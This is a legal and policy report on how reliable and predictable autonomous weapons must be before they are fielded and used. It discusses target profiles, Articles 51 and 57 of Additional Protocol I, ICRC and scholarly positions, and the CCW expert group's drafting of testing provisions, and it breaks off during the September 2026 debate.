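# Reliability and Robustness of Autonomous Weapons: What Must Be Known Before They Are Fielded and Used

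## Autonomous weapons and the three decisions about them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. One of the oldest examples still on sale is the Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead in its fuselage. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), sells it for destroying air defences and advertises that forces can launch it "without prior intelligence on the target's location". A crew fires it from a canister on land or on a ship, and it then patrols an assigned area. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, it attacks any hostile radar that switches on nearby by homing in on the radar's signal. Weapons that wait in the air like this for a target to appear are called loitering munitions.

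The person who launches a Harpy knows what kind of object it will strike and which area it will patrol, but not which radar it will hit, or where or when, because that depends on when enemy crews switch their radars on. Nobody can know at launch who will be beside the radar when the warhead explodes. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describe the same gap for loitering munitions in general, whose operators can anticipate the broad category of target but may be uncertain of the time and place of the attack. They add that it remains unclear whether any force has fielded the Harpy in an autonomous mode. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY* (2025), does call it "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system". A force that uses it that way must find out before launch whatever it needs to know about the weapon's behaviour.

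### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of armed conflict and has called on states to adopt new rules for autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors take readings of its surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio emissions. The weapon strikes if these readings match its target profile, which is a pattern of sensor readings.

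A profile consists of things a sensor can measure, but the user wants to hit something defined by its military role, such as an enemy troop carrier. The profile can therefore only approximate the intended target, as Bode and Watts point out. The approximation is better for some targets than for others. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to match the sonar signature and shape of a particular type of enemy submarine, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will also match similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

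None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine that explodes when enough weight presses on it has a crude target profile. The US Department of Defense uses much the same definition as the ICRC and includes weapons that an operator can watch and override, as long as they can select and engage targets without further input. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard view" and find it too broad for most purposes because it covers landmines, missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and, read literally, even a trained combat dog.

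Some definitions are narrower. Britain's Ministry of Defence formerly reserved the term "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. But such a definition would leave out the Harpy, whose user faces the difficulty described above. That difficulty comes from the interval between activation and strike, which can be as long for a simple weapon as for a sophisticated one. The broad definition is therefore more useful for questions about reliability. Lundgren and Wood keep it as a base to which others can add detail, but specify that the weapon must be machine-based and that a temporary malfunction does not remove it from the category.

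States adopted a similar characterisation by consensus on 4 September 2026 in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before adoption that personnel picking out a specific group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation, is different from giving the system a class of targets and letting it select objects within that class. Giving the system a class does not take a weapon outside the characterisation. The Harpy is therefore still covered, because "any enemy radar in this area" is a class.

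The agreed text refers to weapons and components "operating together". In a network of sensors and launchers, however, the components that operate together may change with the circumstances, as Aurel Sari observes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). For example, the data for two successive strikes may come from different sensors. Anyone testing or reviewing such a weapon must therefore first decide which components are part of it.

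The GGE's text also covers only *lethal* systems. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) drop that word because, they argue, lethality depends on how a force uses a weapon, and a strike can do harm without killing anyone.

### Weapons in use, and software that only advises

Several kinds of weapon already in service fit the definition or have a mode that does. The ICRC lists five:

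- close-in weapon systems, typically rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship or base;
- active protection systems, which intercept rockets and missiles aimed at an armoured vehicle;
- sensor-fused munitions, which search for vehicles beneath them as they fall;
- some loitering munitions;
- mines.

Armed forces have mostly restricted their use of these weapons tightly. They typically use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator almost always supervises in real time and can intervene. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why this arrangement helps the user of the older defensive systems. The user sits near the weapon, notices when the surroundings change and can switch it off. The target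 profile is also simple (a projectile in the sky), so the user has a fair idea of what might trigger the weapon and roughly where the force will fall.

Whether a target will still be lawful when the strike comes is easier to foresee for some targets than for others. A warship or a military radar is military by nature and will almost certainly still be a lawful target. A civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target only while it carries them, and it may have returned to its ordinary route before the weapon finds it. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues from this contrast that states should restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts of the GGE's text included this limit, but it was later removed.

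Mines are the main exception to this restraint. Armed forces used them far more freely, and the harm to civilians led states to restrict them and then to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also sees restraint weakening now, as militaries invest in swarms, offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, and weapons for use against a wider range of targets and in more situations.

Whether a loitering munition counts as an autonomous weapon can depend on how it is used. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 models, which at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as requiring an operator to authorise each strike, so these would not count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition when used as advertised. Some models can be used either way. For example, IAI sells the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, as both "Fully Autonomous" and "MITL" (man in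 the loop). An operator in the loop can look at the actual target before the strike, while a user of the autonomous mode must rely only on what he or she learned beforehand.

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes decision-support software, such as a program that sifts surveillance images and proposes possible targets for a person to consider striking. It also excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already chosen. Faulty advice from decision-support software can still lead to unlawful deaths, particularly when people approve it without much checking. But the person who receives the advice has a specific object to consider and, at least in principle, can decide not to strike. If the same software is connected to a launcher that fires on its output, with nobody deciding in between, the combination is an autonomous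 weapon.

### Who decides, and when

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded and sick, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements them, contains the main rules on attacks and on reviewing new weapons. The protocol's principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions are the steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to verify targets and spare civilians.

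Applying these rules to an autonomous weapon requires some idea of how it will perform. Three groups of people need that knowledge, each at a different point in the weapon's life.

Government lawyers need to know how reliable a weapon is for the legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a radar-hunting munition, the lawyers would ask whether forces can direct it at enemy radars at all in the conditions where they would normally use it. The treaty binds only its parties. Turkey, which has not joined, stated at the GGE in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations.

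A senior official or officer then decides whether to approve the weapon for fielding, which means releasing it to the armed forces for operational use. A lawful weapon can still perform too badly to field. Approval also limits use to the targets, places, weather, duration and number of strikes for which the weapon has passed its tests. In the radar example, the approving official might limit the munition to certain radar types and to a few hours in the air. A notice of a 2026 briefing, posted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, places both legal reviews and assurance (gathering evidence that a system works as it should) in the procurement phase. The lawyers and the approving official may therefore use much of the same evidence.

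The last decision is made by the user, who is either the commander who plans or decides on a particular attack or the operator who activates the weapon. After activation, the weapon can strike with no further human action. The user has to judge what the weapon will do in a particular place at a particular time, which is a narrower question than those in the other two decisions and in some ways a harder one. For example, a user attacking an air-defence radar in a valley needs to know whether other transmitters there could be confused with it by the weapon's seeker. Boulanin and colleagues note that users of such weapons can commit to force further in advance than users of traditional ones, relying on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike. The ICRC concludes that the attack begins at activation and that the user must assess every strike that could follow, across the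 whole area and period of operation, though it acknowledges that views differ on when an attack starts.

Only the user can study the valley. The user cannot run trials there, however, and depends on what the lawyers and the approving official, who see the test results, have established and passed on.

### Reliability, robustness and predictability

Suppose a loitering munition uses a camera to find and strike tanks. On a desert test range, in clear weather, it hits the right vehicle in 98 trials out of 100. This hit rate measures its reliability, which is how seldom it fails at its task under stated conditions. In fog the rate falls to 60 out of 100, so the weapon lacks robustness, which is how well performance holds when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Over a city on a clear day, the camera works as well as it did in the desert, but the streets hold a mixture of buses, cranes and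 army lorries that nobody has mapped, and the user cannot say which vehicle will trigger the weapon or who will be nearby. The user therefore lacks predictability, the ability to foresee what the weapon will do, and with what effects, in a given place and time.

A weapon can be predictable without being reliable, and vice versa. A munition that fails every time in fog is unreliable there but predictable, so a sensible user would not launch it in fog. A Harpy that never missed a radar would be highly reliable, but its user still could not predict which radar it would hit.

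Bode and Watts draw the lines differently. They divide predictability into a technical side, whether the system performs as accurately and consistently as it did in testing, and an operational side, whether people can anticipate its individual actions. The technical side overlaps with what this report calls reliability and robustness. The factors they list for the operational side are the complexity of the task, the complexity of the environment and the number of systems interacting. A weapon can therefore become less predictable when a force moves it to a new place, even if its software has not changed.

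Autonomous weapons are likely to perform worse in war than on the test range. Most target recognition software can reliably detect only large, distinct objects such as tanks and radar installations, and Bode and Watts report that bad weather, cluttered backgrounds and decoys all degrade it. Enemies will also try to disrupt the weapons. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict because of hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and unforeseen interactions with other weapons.

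Machine learning makes a weapon's software harder to review. In conventional software, an engineer writes a rule, such as "strike if the signal has this frequency and this pulse pattern", and a reviewer can read it. With machine learning, engineers instead show a program many examples, such as labelled pictures of tanks, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. No specification describes the resulting behaviour, so people have to discover it largely by trying the system out, and it may work reliably only where conditions resemble the examples. As of 2023, Bode and Watts could find references to AI in only two of the loitering munitions they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, but the ICRC now says that AI is rapidly being integrated into targeting.

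A system that keeps learning after activation is a harder case, because by the time it strikes it may no longer behave as it did in the tests it passed. Lundgren and Wood think such a system almost certainly could not undergo the testing that fielding requires, and the ICRC regards it as likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in any use. Engineers can avoid this problem by freezing the software before the trials, so that they test the same program the user will activate. They still have to find out how far its results in one set of conditions hold in another.

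## Why the user must know how the weapon performs

The need to know how an autonomous weapon performs follows from duties that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions imposes on anyone who attacks. Most of these duties are in Article 51, which protects civilians against attack, and Article 57, which sets out precautions. Neither the Conventions nor the protocol mentions software, sensors or failure rates, but a user who knows nothing about a weapon's behaviour cannot carry out these duties. People who accept this still disagree about how much the user must know, and especially about whether the user must be able to explain what the weapon does or may rely on good test results.

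### From the rules on attack to knowledge of the weapon

Article 57 places duties on the people "who plan or decide upon an attack". Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 argues in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that machines do not apply legal rules. He therefore rejects the question, which diplomats sometimes ask, of whether an autonomous weapon could follow the law. In his view, a weapon programmed to strike the heat patterns of armoured vehicles only carries out a process, and the commander relies on that process when judging whether the attack is lawful. The ICRC likewise holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. The user must therefore foresee how the weapon will select its strikes in order to apply the law to them.

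Suppose a commander wants to destroy enemy troop carriers as they move along a road through farmland. The available weapon is a loitering munition that will search the road for two hours and strike the first vehicle that matches its target profile. Farmers use the same road, and some of their tractors pull large trailers.

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one. The commander can direct the munition only by choosing its profile, search area and hours of operation. Whether those choices direct the attack at troop carriers depends on what else on the road fits the profile. In a similar example, the ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it, or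 does not know which other objects could trigger it. On this reading, the commander breaks the law by launching the munition without that knowledge, even if it hits a troop carrier.

The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), requires attackers to weigh the civilian harm that "may be expected" against the anticipated military advantage, and Article 57 obliges planners to refrain from attacks that would break the rule. Planners therefore need some basis for estimating the harm. Suppose ten troop carriers and forty tractors will use the road during the two hours, and that in trials on similar roads the munition responded to 90% of carriers and 5% of tractors. On average, nine carriers and two tractors would match the profile, so the chance that the munition strikes a tractor is about 2 in 11. If dust raises the figure for tractors to 30%, about twelve of them would match, and the munition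 becomes more likely to hit a tractor than a carrier. A commander told only that the weapon "recognises 90% of troop carriers" cannot make either estimate.

The same figures also affect the expected military advantage, because a munition that destroys a tractor gains none. Poor reliability can therefore raise an attack's expected harm and lower its expected advantage. The ICRC adds that the user must count reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damage to a city's essential services. The user must also consider how the possible strikes relate to each other. When a force launches several loitering munitions at radars to breach an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the user may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Without such a connection, each strike must be justifiable by its own advantage, so the user needs some idea of how many strikes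 to expect and against what.

The precautions in Article 57 raise further questions about performance:

- **Verifying targets.** Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. The commander on the farm road will not see the vehicle before the strike and depends on how well the munition separates carriers from tractors.
- **Choosing the weapon.** Planners must choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm. Comparing the munition with, say, a missile whose crew can see the target requires performance figures for both.
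- **Calling off the attack.** Attackers who find that a target is not a lawful one, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, must stop or suspend the attack. The commander needs to know whether the radio link will hold and how quickly the munition responds. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, an autonomous military system may operate where communications are blocked and faster than a commander can intervene.

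"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations, which limits what a user must find out. An officer under fire cannot commission a new trial, and the ICRC accepts that people decide on the information reasonably available to them. But it does not accept that the choice of an autonomous weapon can itself excuse a missing precaution. If another available weapon would have allowed a person to check the target before the strike, the rules may require the user to choose that weapon. The prohibition of indiscriminate attacks has no exception for what is not feasible, so a commander who cannot find out what will trigger the munition on that road cannot lawfully use it there.

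The legal standard is what the commander had good reason to expect at the time of the decision. For an autonomous weapon, much of that reason has to come from tests. A launch without adequate knowledge does not become lawful because it turns out well, and an unforeseeable malfunction after a well-founded launch does not prove that the commander broke the rules on proportionality or precautions. The articles require foresight about the effects of a particular attack, but not an understanding of software as such. They do not specify a failure rate, so how much reliability is enough remains a separate question.

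### Moyes on control, area and time

Moyes wrote his paper for a CCW meeting of experts in Geneva. His organisation coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and he developed the idea with Heather Roff, his co-author on *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The idea has two premises. The first is that most people would find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. On this account, whether a person controls a weapon or merely starts it depends in large part on what that person knows.

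Some of that knowledge depends on the technology. Moyes calls a technology *predictable* if people can expect it to respond in certain ways, and *transparent* if practical users can understand how it works. A *reliable* technology is not prone to failure, and its designers have made sure that its failures do not cause outcomes people should avoid. Readers can easily miss this last requirement when a test report gives only a failure rate. Two munitions might each fail on five flights in a hundred, but if one drops into a field with its warhead disarmed and the other dives at the nearest vehicle, their users face very different risks.

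The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. The outcome includes the consequences that the commander wants to avoid. For the technology, the user must know which objects the weapon will treat as targets, including any the commander does not intend, and how it applies force. A heavy warhead that scatters fragments over a wide radius endangers bystanders whom a narrow armour-piercing projectile might not harm. Context includes the presence of civilians and civilian objects. Different people and systems may supply this information, but Moyes insists that it must be combined at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement.

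In his view, predictability depends partly on the technology but more fundamentally on how it interacts with a particular environment. This is the basis of his best-known argument, that a larger area and a longer duration reduce control. If the munition searches a circle 10 kilometres in radius instead of 5, it covers four times as much ground, and the commander has to know what is on all of it. If it flies for four hours instead of one, people and vehicles have more time to enter or leave in ways the commander could not anticipate. The information used at launch goes out of date, and the commander's aims may change while the weapon is still searching.

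The argument is hard to dispute when the environments being compared are equally complex. Moyes acknowledges that a user may understand a large stretch of sea better than a much smaller area on land. But the argument concerns the user's knowledge, not the weapon's accuracy. The munition's camera may distinguish carriers from tractors as well in the fourth hour as in the first, so a force could have excellent test results and still lose control by letting the weapon search for too long.

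Moyes also worries about how broadly states might define an "attack". The law requires a judgement about each attack, and he accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects. But if states came to treat a day of autonomous operations across a whole region as a single attack, one judgement at the start would cover all of it. A commander could approve the operation for its broad expected results even though it contained strikes that would be unlawful on their own. The ICRC defines an attack more narrowly, as each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a person or object. This definition leaves less room to stretch the term, although the user must still make all the judgements in advance.

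Moyes does not expect users to foresee a weapon's effects perfectly. Armed forces already accept some uncertainty about the effects of ordinary weapons and have limited information about the places where they use them. He asks states to decide how much knowledge is sufficient.

### The ICRC on "blind firing"

In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC described predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human intent to the eventual consequences of an attack. It devoted a chapter of *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) to both properties, and in 2021 it called for new binding rules. Its most detailed account of what a user must know is in its position paper of October 2025, reissued that December with an executive summary.

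The paper breaks a weapon's performance into parts that can fail separately. On the farm road, for example, the target profile may be so broad that a tractor with a trailer fits it. Dust may keep the camera from detecting the features the profile requires. The software may misclassify a clear image. Even if all of these work, the munition may miss the carrier in its final dive and hit a house beside the road. A single overall hit rate combines all of these failures, so a user who has only that number cannot tell which of them to worry about most.

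According to the ICRC, users must understand how the sensors work, how the designers defined the target profile, and what effects to expect in the circumstances of the attack. They must also understand the risk of error or malfunction, whether from the design, the surroundings or tampering, and how the weapon reacts to deception and other enemy countermeasures. Using a weapon whose effects one cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain would be "tantamount to blind firing", like shooting into a dark room, where a soldier may hit an enemy fighter without having directed the shot at one.

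The ICRC applies this reasoning both to the weapon itself and to each attack. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and every use of it is unlawful, if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires in the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A weapon that passes this test can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. For example, launching a tank-hunting munition might be lawful in open desert but would not be over a road full of fleeing civilians. The legal reviewer therefore needs to know how the weapon performs across its expected uses, and the commander needs to know how it will perform in the circumstances of the planned attack.

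The law requires the user to foresee some things that a profile-matching test cannot measure. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may produce similar sensor readings, but it is lawful to attack only the second. If a weapon correctly identified soldiers 99 times out of 100, its user would still not know how many of them were wounded or surrendering. This is much less of a problem with military radars and tanks, because their status seldom changes. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it wants states to prohibit such weapons if they are designed or used to attack people.

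### The risk that remains after testing

*Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), a chapter by the international lawyers Robin Geiß and Henning Lahmann in the *Research Handbook on Remote Warfare*, considers whether humanitarian law, which states wrote for humans to follow, is suitable for governing the conduct of such weapons at all. According to *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a research summary by the University of Glasgow, where Geiß then taught, the chapter found the law unclear about how states should test these weapons under Article 36, about human-machine interaction, and about the requirement of meaningful human control. If the law does not settle what testing must establish, a commander cannot assume that an approved weapon comes with the knowledge that Articles 51 and 57 require.

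In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a statement to the same Geneva meeting for which Moyes wrote, Geiß (2016) observes that any weapon can malfunction in combat, even after a thorough review. The concern with autonomous weapons is that they remain less predictable than other weapons even after thorough testing. He calls this "predictable unpredictability". Nobody can say which error an autonomous weapon will make, but a state that sends one into a complex battle knows in advance that errors are likely.

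Geiß proposes duties that grow with the danger. He thinks others go too far when they conclude from this risk that states should ban autonomous weapons, or when they regard whatever risk remains after the legal review as generally acceptable. The duties would be light if a force used the weapon in a defined area with no people in it, and very strict in a busy city. His ways of reducing the risk include automatic deactivation, real-time monitoring and cautious programming, under which a weapon double-checks a target or does not shoot first. A user who follows this approach needs to know the setting as well as the test results, because the setting determines how much protection is needed against errors that the tests missed.

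Geiß and Lahmann (2024), in *Introduction to Research Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, apply a similar scale to military AI in general. They argue that a system with targeting functions should receive far more thorough scrutiny, both before and during deployment, than one that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. On their view, then, learning how the system behaves must continue after a successful trial.

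Concern about unpredictability extends beyond lawyers and people who oppose autonomous weapons on principle. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus examines three prominent ethical objections to these weapons: that nobody would be responsible for their actions, that their use violates human dignity, and that they replace human agency with an artificial kind. He finds that some of these arguments fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones, but still concludes that autonomous weapons are currently problematic because they are unpredictable.

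### Explanation or tested performance

The ICRC wants users to be able to understand, predict and explain what an autonomous weapon does. The need to predict follows fairly directly from Articles 51 and 57. It is less obvious why a user who can predict the effects of an attack should also have to explain how the weapon produces them.

The ICRC supports its position by comparing autonomous weapons to precision-guided munitions, which are usually not autonomous. A commander who uses a laser-guided bomb has to know that smoke can interfere with the laser, and one who uses a GPS-guided bomb has to know that an enemy can feed it false signals. The ICRC argues that without this knowledge, the commander could not judge whether an attack would be lawful or even useful against an enemy who took such countermeasures. In the same way, the user of an autonomous weapon must understand how its sensors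 and algorithms measure and process the physical world, and whether darkness, weather or enemy action could affect them.

The commander needs to know that smoke defeats the laser but does not need to know much optics. Trials in smoke could have established that fact without any theory. The person choosing the weapon may need no explanation beyond a dependable list of the conditions in which it fails.

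That list is hard to complete. Engineers know that a laser-guided bomb needs laser light to reflect off the target and reach the seeker, so they can expect trouble from smoke, fog and dust, including combinations that nobody has tried. A recognition program trained on labelled pictures offers no such principle. If it learned to associate tanks with some feature of the desert backgrounds in its training pictures, testers might not discover this until they tried it elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) identifies two risks that make the problem worse: operators find targeting systems based on machine learning hard to understand or audit, and gaps in validation, together with excessive trust in the outputs, make failures harder to notice in stressful or unfamiliar conditions. Those are also the conditions in which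 test results provide the least guidance and an explanation would be most valuable.

A defender of tested performance can reply that the law concerns effects and has never demanded certainty about them. An artillery crew cannot say exactly where the next shell will land, but it knows how shells scatter at a given range, and that can be enough to judge whether firing near a village is lawful. The ICRC objects that the behaviour of complex swarms can be known only through probability distributions tied to anticipated inputs from the environment, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate their effects on that basis. But the artillery crew also relies on a probability distribution. The standard should be whether the distribution is narrow enough and still applies at the place of the attack.

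The defender can add that critics often ask for a single reliability figure, though a weapon's reliability depends on the setting. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a reply to the claim that such weapons are too unreliable for lawful or moral use, objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. The munition on the farm road, for example, might be dependable against tanks in a desert but dangerous among tractors. Its poor results among tractors are a reason not to use it there, but they do not show that it is unacceptable everywhere.

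This reply is persuasive where the conditions of the attack resemble those of the tests, but much weaker where they differ, because a failure rate measured in one place is not enough to tell whether the weapon will fail as often in another. Someone has to judge which differences matter, and that requires at least a partial understanding of what the weapon responds to. An enemy can make this judgment harder by studying the recognition program and finding a disguise or decoy that the testers never considered, whereas studying artillery shells does not change how they scatter. The need for explanation therefore grows as the conditions of an attack differ more from those of the tests. It may be slight for a weapon that strikes warships in a closed stretch of sea and considerable for one that hunts vehicles near a town.

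The two positions are closer in practice than the words "understand, predict and explain" suggest. The ICRC wants users to be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and to understand its sensors, target profile, potential effects and risk of error. A user could do all of this without being able to trace how a neural network turned one image into one output. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) takes a similar middle position, that people must understand the parameters of a weapon's functions and be able to vouch for its behaviour when they cannot intervene. Solving the knowledge problem then depends on how well developers build and test the weapon, and how well forces inform its users, keep it up to date and limit its deployment.

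Disagreement remains over machine learning. The ICRC argues that some weapons that use it are probably indiscriminate by nature, but its wording varies on how many. Its legal argument concentrates on weapons whose functioning can change after an attack begins, and on complex swarms whose members may together behave in ways nobody designed. Later in the paper, its list of proposed rules gives weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as examples of those likely to have unpredictable effects, without limiting them to systems that keep learning.

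The objection to software that is still changing is much stronger than the objection to opaque software in general, because test results may not hold after the software changes. This problem does not apply to frozen software. Suppose a frozen program recognises one class of warship, and a navy uses it only in waters with no civilian shipping. Even if nobody can explain the program's individual outputs, the user can still say what will trigger it and what is likely to happen. Opacity alone does not make that weapon impossible to direct, but it may leave a failure undiscovered, which is a reason for strict limits on the weapon's use.

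Explanation is also useful after an attack. Geiß imagines a commander who fields a thoroughly tested and properly authorised weapon that unexpectedly violates the law in a complex battle. The commander was neither reckless nor negligent, and a machine has no intentions. The system may also be too complex for investigators to prove what went wrong. If the violated rule requires fault, it may then be impossible to hold the state responsible. Geiß suggests that states could adopt strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, or presume fault unless the state disproves it. They could also consider whether the state took proper steps to reduce the risk before deploying the weapon. Good test results would help the commander, but they would not explain why this particular strike went wrong.

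Some objections would remain however well a weapon was tested or explained. In *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Geiß argued that a human being must always have the final decision and control over matters of life and death. Moyes, too, says that his argument about human judgement does not depend on what future weapons can do. For both writers, lawful use requires knowledge of the weapon, but a person would still have to make the legal judgement even if the weapon were perfectly reliable.

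### What is law and what is proposal

These arguments mix rules that already bind states with readings of those rules and with ideas for new ones. The table separates them.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Attackers must direct attacks at military objectives, refrain from indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and take feasible precautions. | Binding on parties to Additional Protocol I. The ICRC also considers these rules customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. |
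| Users must be able to foresee an autonomous weapon's effects well enough to apply those rules. | An interpretation, but one that follows closely from the treaty text. |
| An attack begins at activation, and the user must assess every possible strike at that point. | The ICRC's interpretation. Views differ on when an attack begins. |
| Weapons that users cannot understand, predict or explain are indiscriminate by nature. | The ICRC's interpretation. The case is strong for weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weaker for those that are only hard to explain. |
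| States should recognise a requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks. | A proposal by Article 36, which Moyes bases partly on the structure of existing law. |
| A treaty should prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and restrict the targets, area, duration and scale of others. | The ICRC's proposal. |
| States should accept strict or presumed liability for harm by autonomous weapons. | A suggestion by Geiß for future law. |

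The ICRC says that its proposals are grounded in existing law and that a rigorous reading of the current rules should already lead states to many of the same limits. It also concedes that existing law does not answer every question and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. A treaty would therefore restate some obligations and create others, and states would probably disagree about which were new. Moyes similarly argues that the law's structure implies some boundaries on what machines may do without human judgement, but not very narrow ones, and that existing law is insufficient on its own.

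*Law at the Speed of AI* records that US policy requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A government can adopt such a policy without accepting that international law requires it, and can later change it.

According to Geiß, the main weakness of the existing law is its lack of detail. Article 1 of each Geneva Convention requires states to ensure respect for the law in all circumstances, and he thinks a duty to reduce the risks of autonomous weapons could be based on it. Each state would have to do whatever a reasonable state would do. However, a new technology has few established standards or practical experiences by which to judge what is reasonable, and without them he expects the duty to remain an "empty shell". Commanders can already derive from Articles 51 and 57 that they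 must know how the munition will behave on the farm road, but they cannot derive how many trials they need, in how much dust and among how many tractors.

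## What states have agreed on testing and predictability

The Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva had a chance to add some of the detail that Articles 51 and 57 leave out. Its task was to write a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, collected these elements in a draft called the rolling text, which he revised as states commented. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and worked by consensus, so any state could block a sentence.

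The wording of one provision on testing changed at least three times between December 2025 and September 2026. Much of the argument was about a few adjectives that affect what trials a testing team should run and whether a weapon can fail them.

### From the December draft to the September session

Moyes's organisation, Article 36 (2025), complained that an early version of the text, from November 2024, did not clearly require users to understand a system and its potential effects in the context of use.

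The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) dealt with foresight in three places. The first was a ban on using LAWS "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The second was a list of control measures, under which states should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The third, in a later part on the weapon's life cycle, called for states to use testing and evaluation, including "realistic simulations", as well as guidance and training for commanders and operators, to ensure that people understand what the weapons can and cannot do in their expected use and what effects to anticipate in different circumstances.

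Neither "predictable" nor "reliable" appeared in that draft. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that participants in an online consultation in January pointed out that earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was gone. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, the Stop Killer Robots coalition asked states to restore the terms and negotiate the text into a binding instrument. According to WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the number of governments willing to open negotiations on the basis of the draft as it stood rose from over 40 to over 70 during that session.

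Losing "predictable" was not as serious as losing "reliable", because a user who can anticipate a weapon's effects can predict them. Nothing similar replaced "reliable". A commander might correctly anticipate that a munition will mistakenly hit a tractor on one flight in four, but the munition would still be unreliable.

Both words were back in the draft final report that the chair circulated on 7 July 2026. According to the ICRC's description in August, the draft called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments, and for identification, selection and engagement functions that are adequately predictable and reliable. It also introduced requirements for traceability and explainability. The ICRC urged states to keep all of this. When states debated the provision on 2 September, as paragraph 40, the text no longer included the words "realistic", "variable" and "adequately".

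### What the disputed words would mean for a testing team

The record of that debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), is an automatic transcript with no official standing. It is a fair guide to what delegations wanted, but it is unreliable for their exact words. To see what was at stake, suppose a team is testing the loitering munition from the farm road example, which is meant to strike troop carriers and must not strike tractors.

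Mexico and Australia wanted the word "realistic" restored before "simulations". Mexico argued that the systems' limits and possible algorithmic bias make it necessary to test them in conditions as unpredictable as real combat. Ukraine went further and said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. If the text said only "simulations", the team could show the recognition software clean computer-generated pictures of carriers on an empty road and record that it had run a simulation. A realistic simulation would also have to include the tractors, the trailers and the dust.

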